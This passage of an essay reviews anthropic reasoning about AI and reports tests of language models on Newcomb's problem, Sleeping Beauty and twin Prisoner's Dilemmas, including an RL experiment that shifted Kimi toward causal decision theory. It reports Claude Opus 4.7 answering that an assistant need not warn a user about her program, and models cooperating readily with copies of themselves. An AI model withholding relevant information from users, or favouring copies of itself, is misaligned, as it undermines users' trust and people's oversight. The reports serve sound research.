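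*Anthropically Blind*, a 2023 LessWrong essay, objected that the reasoning behind the anthropic shadow is inconsistent over time, most clearly when the danger threatens people who already exist. Someone in 1950 deciding how people in 2000 should respond to fifty years without a nuclear war would want them to lower their estimate of the risk. If the people in 2000 refuse because they could not have observed anything else, they abandon a plan that the person in 1950 had good reason to make. Armstrong used the same kind of argument for Beauty's bets. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas also denied that the shadow biases estimates of risk.

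Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) applies selection effects directly to AI. Several writers had argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do it too. But as with Bostrom's example of life on Earth, we would see evolution's success however rare it was, so that success alone is weak evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

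Shulman and Bostrom concluded that one can answer the objection completely or in part, depending on which anthropic principle is right. SIA favours hypotheses on which intelligence evolves often, because they contain more observers. If intelligence arises on one planet in ten instead of one in a million, there are 100,000 times as many observers. Under SSA, they had to look at the evolutionary record. Octopuses and humans both became clever, although their last common ancestor had a very simple nervous system. Our existence didn't require clever octopuses, so the selection effect can't explain them, and they are some evidence that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not very hard. An unlikely origin of life would matter less for AI, because programmers don't have to start from chemistry.

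Katja Grace argued in 2010 that if SIA makes young civilisations common, the apparent absence of older ones suggests that most die out before they spread through space. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) later used the timing of major evolutionary steps to argue that intelligent life is probably rare. But Mills and colleagues (2025) doubted that evolution had to pass through any extremely unlikely steps, and suggested that complex life developed when conditions on Earth allowed it.

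This dispute may be less important for AI than it seemed in 2012. Instead of copying evolution, engineers trained neural networks on text that people had written. The abilities of those networks are much better evidence about what engineers can build than the abilities of an octopus.

### Doubts about the research

Solving these puzzles would not necessarily make AI safer, even if future AIs will face them. Dai had mostly given up working on decision theory because he feared it would help the builders of unsafe AI as much as the builders of safe AI. He thought that AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, would fail because of its decision theory, and that people trying to make practical versions of it had not noticed. Publishing a better theory might remove an obstacle for them. It would also leave so many other problems unsolved that the chance of building a friendly AI, one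 whose goals are good for people, would still be tiny. He preferred to wait until people could copy human brains in software or make themselves more intelligent.

Another LessWrong user replied that so few people were involved that their silence would hardly slow anyone down. The user argued that even a small chance of building a friendly AI was worth pursuing, because it could make the world safe permanently, while avoiding a disaster for now would not prevent a later one. The user added that the group could do the research without publishing it. Dai answered that secrets are hard to keep, and that LessWrong's small group was a large share of everyone working on decision theory for AI.

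The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* says that designing an aligned AI requires more theory than designing a misaligned one. This is plausible for some subjects, such as how to give a machine human values. Decision theory seems a poor example, because an AI whose goal is to make paperclips would benefit from a good answer to Newcomb's problem as much as one whose goal is to help people.

A machine-learning researcher raised a different doubt in a later LessWrong discussion, noting that nobody writes a decision theory into a neural network. UDT helps us little in understanding AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, or OpenAI Five, which plays a team video game. The researcher expected MIRI's theories to help just as little with the first powerful AI systems. Those systems would probably not be far above human level, so ordinary machine-learning methods might be enough to make them safe. People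 could then use the systems to help with the harder theoretical problems.

MIRI's staff said they studied decision theory because its puzzles revealed gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, not because they wanted to make AI follow a particular theory. Evolution produced brains that can reason about probability without knowing probability theory, and engineers might similarly build a reasoning machine by trial and error. But the engineers would find it hard to predict which designs were safe or trace a failure to its cause. MIRI compared this to rocket engineering, which is easier for people who already understand gravity.

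Someone else in the discussion pointed out that ordinary decision theory, game theory and probability theory had been useful for building systems like AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The critic had claimed only that if powerful AI arrived soon, it would be surprising if MIRI's newer theories had influenced how people built it. So far that seems right, since the leading systems of 2026 are trained language models and UDT has no obvious role in their design. MIRI may still be right that engineers would benefit from a better theory, but that does not mean the theory will be ready when they need it.

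### Tests of language models

Trained systems may still learn a way of making decisions, even if nobody intended them to. Researchers have tested language models for this since 2024. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues found in December 2024 that generally more capable models, and models better at decision theory, were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

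Oesterheld's questions became a benchmark called DTBench, which Epoch AI describes as a set of 537 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers and measure how well a model reasons about such problems. Random guessing scores 40% on them. The other 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take one box, and do not count towards the score. Anthropic says the questions with correct answers cover situations in which someone predicts a model's behaviour accurately or the model interacts with copies or near copies of itself.

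Answers to attitude questions can reflect more than a model's views on decision theory. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question in which an assistant notices that a user's machine-learning program will produce an agent more in line with CDT than with EDT. Asked whether the assistant must warn her, Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. This counts as the CDT answer, but according to the post it also depends on other things, since a model may just think that the assistant has no duty to mention the matter.

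There is much less evidence about self-locating beliefs. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty in early 2026. All seven chose one box and answered 1/3. The test was informal. It used only a few runs and asked for the models' "personal" answers, and slight changes in wording altered their stated confidence. Claude could sometimes be persuaded of a halfer view by a series of posts defending it. The models may also have repeated the answers most common in their training text.

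The same test replaced the $1 million with $1,001. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while the other models that answered still took one. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box is now worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001, or about $1,010. EDT and TDT therefore both recommend taking both boxes, so the essay seems wrong to suggest that models that switch were not reasoning from principle. Grok calculated roughly the same two figures and still took one box.

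In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested models' choices instead of their opinions. They had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave them a score from 0% to 100% for how similar the other player was. They collected ten answers for each setting. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed the other player essentially every time. Six models cooperated more as the score rose, and cooperated every time once it reached between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini betrayed the other player at every score, even 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, less often at higher scores, and never at 100%.

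To explain the usual pattern, Kundu and colleagues assume that if one player changes her strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise stays put. Suppose both players get 1 point for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual betrayal, while a lone betrayer gets 2 and the victim loses 1. A player who switches from mutual cooperation to betrayal then expects *b* × 0 + (1 − *b*) × 2 points. She gains nothing by switching if this is at most 1, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 1/2. The rule is the ordinary one from game theory when *b* is 0, and it treats the other player as an exact copy when *b* is 1.

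The models' written reasoning fits this account fairly well. They mostly mentioned their own payoff and seldom the welfare of both players, and at high similarity scores up to 96% of the reasoning used the idea that similar players will decide alike. They were less good at judging similarity. Some cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded even to scores based on random noise. When the models read another model's reasoning and judged its similarity themselves, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. A model that cooperates this easily with players it thinks are similar may be easy to exploit.

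Training can also change these attitudes. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that trained Kimi K2.6 with the payoffs above. The researchers told the model that the other player was another instance of the same model reading the same text. For each prompt, they sampled sixteen answers, graded each by its average payoff against the other fifteen, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

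This method rewards betrayal even though the players are copies, because it grades each answer while treating the others as fixed, as a causal theorist would. If eight of the sixteen answers cooperate, each of those meets seven cooperators and eight betrayers and scores about −0.07 on average. Each betrayer meets eight cooperators and seven betrayers and scores about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens betrayal until all the copies betray and score 0, when they could have scored 1 each by cooperating.

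After 70 steps of training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to say that CDT is the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Kimi said it was irrational to cooperate with a copy in none of twenty attempts before training and in eighteen of twenty afterwards. But it still said no every time the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game. For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory as the correct theory in all 100 answers.

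The experiment answers part of the machine-learning researcher's objection, because it shows that a model can pick up views about decision theory from how its trainers grade it. But the researchers chose a simple setting where the effect would be easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that companies train on anything so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. More varied training with several agents might push models weakly in the same direction, and further training might easily undo the effect. The researchers had no good estimate of how large the effect would be in the training that companies use.
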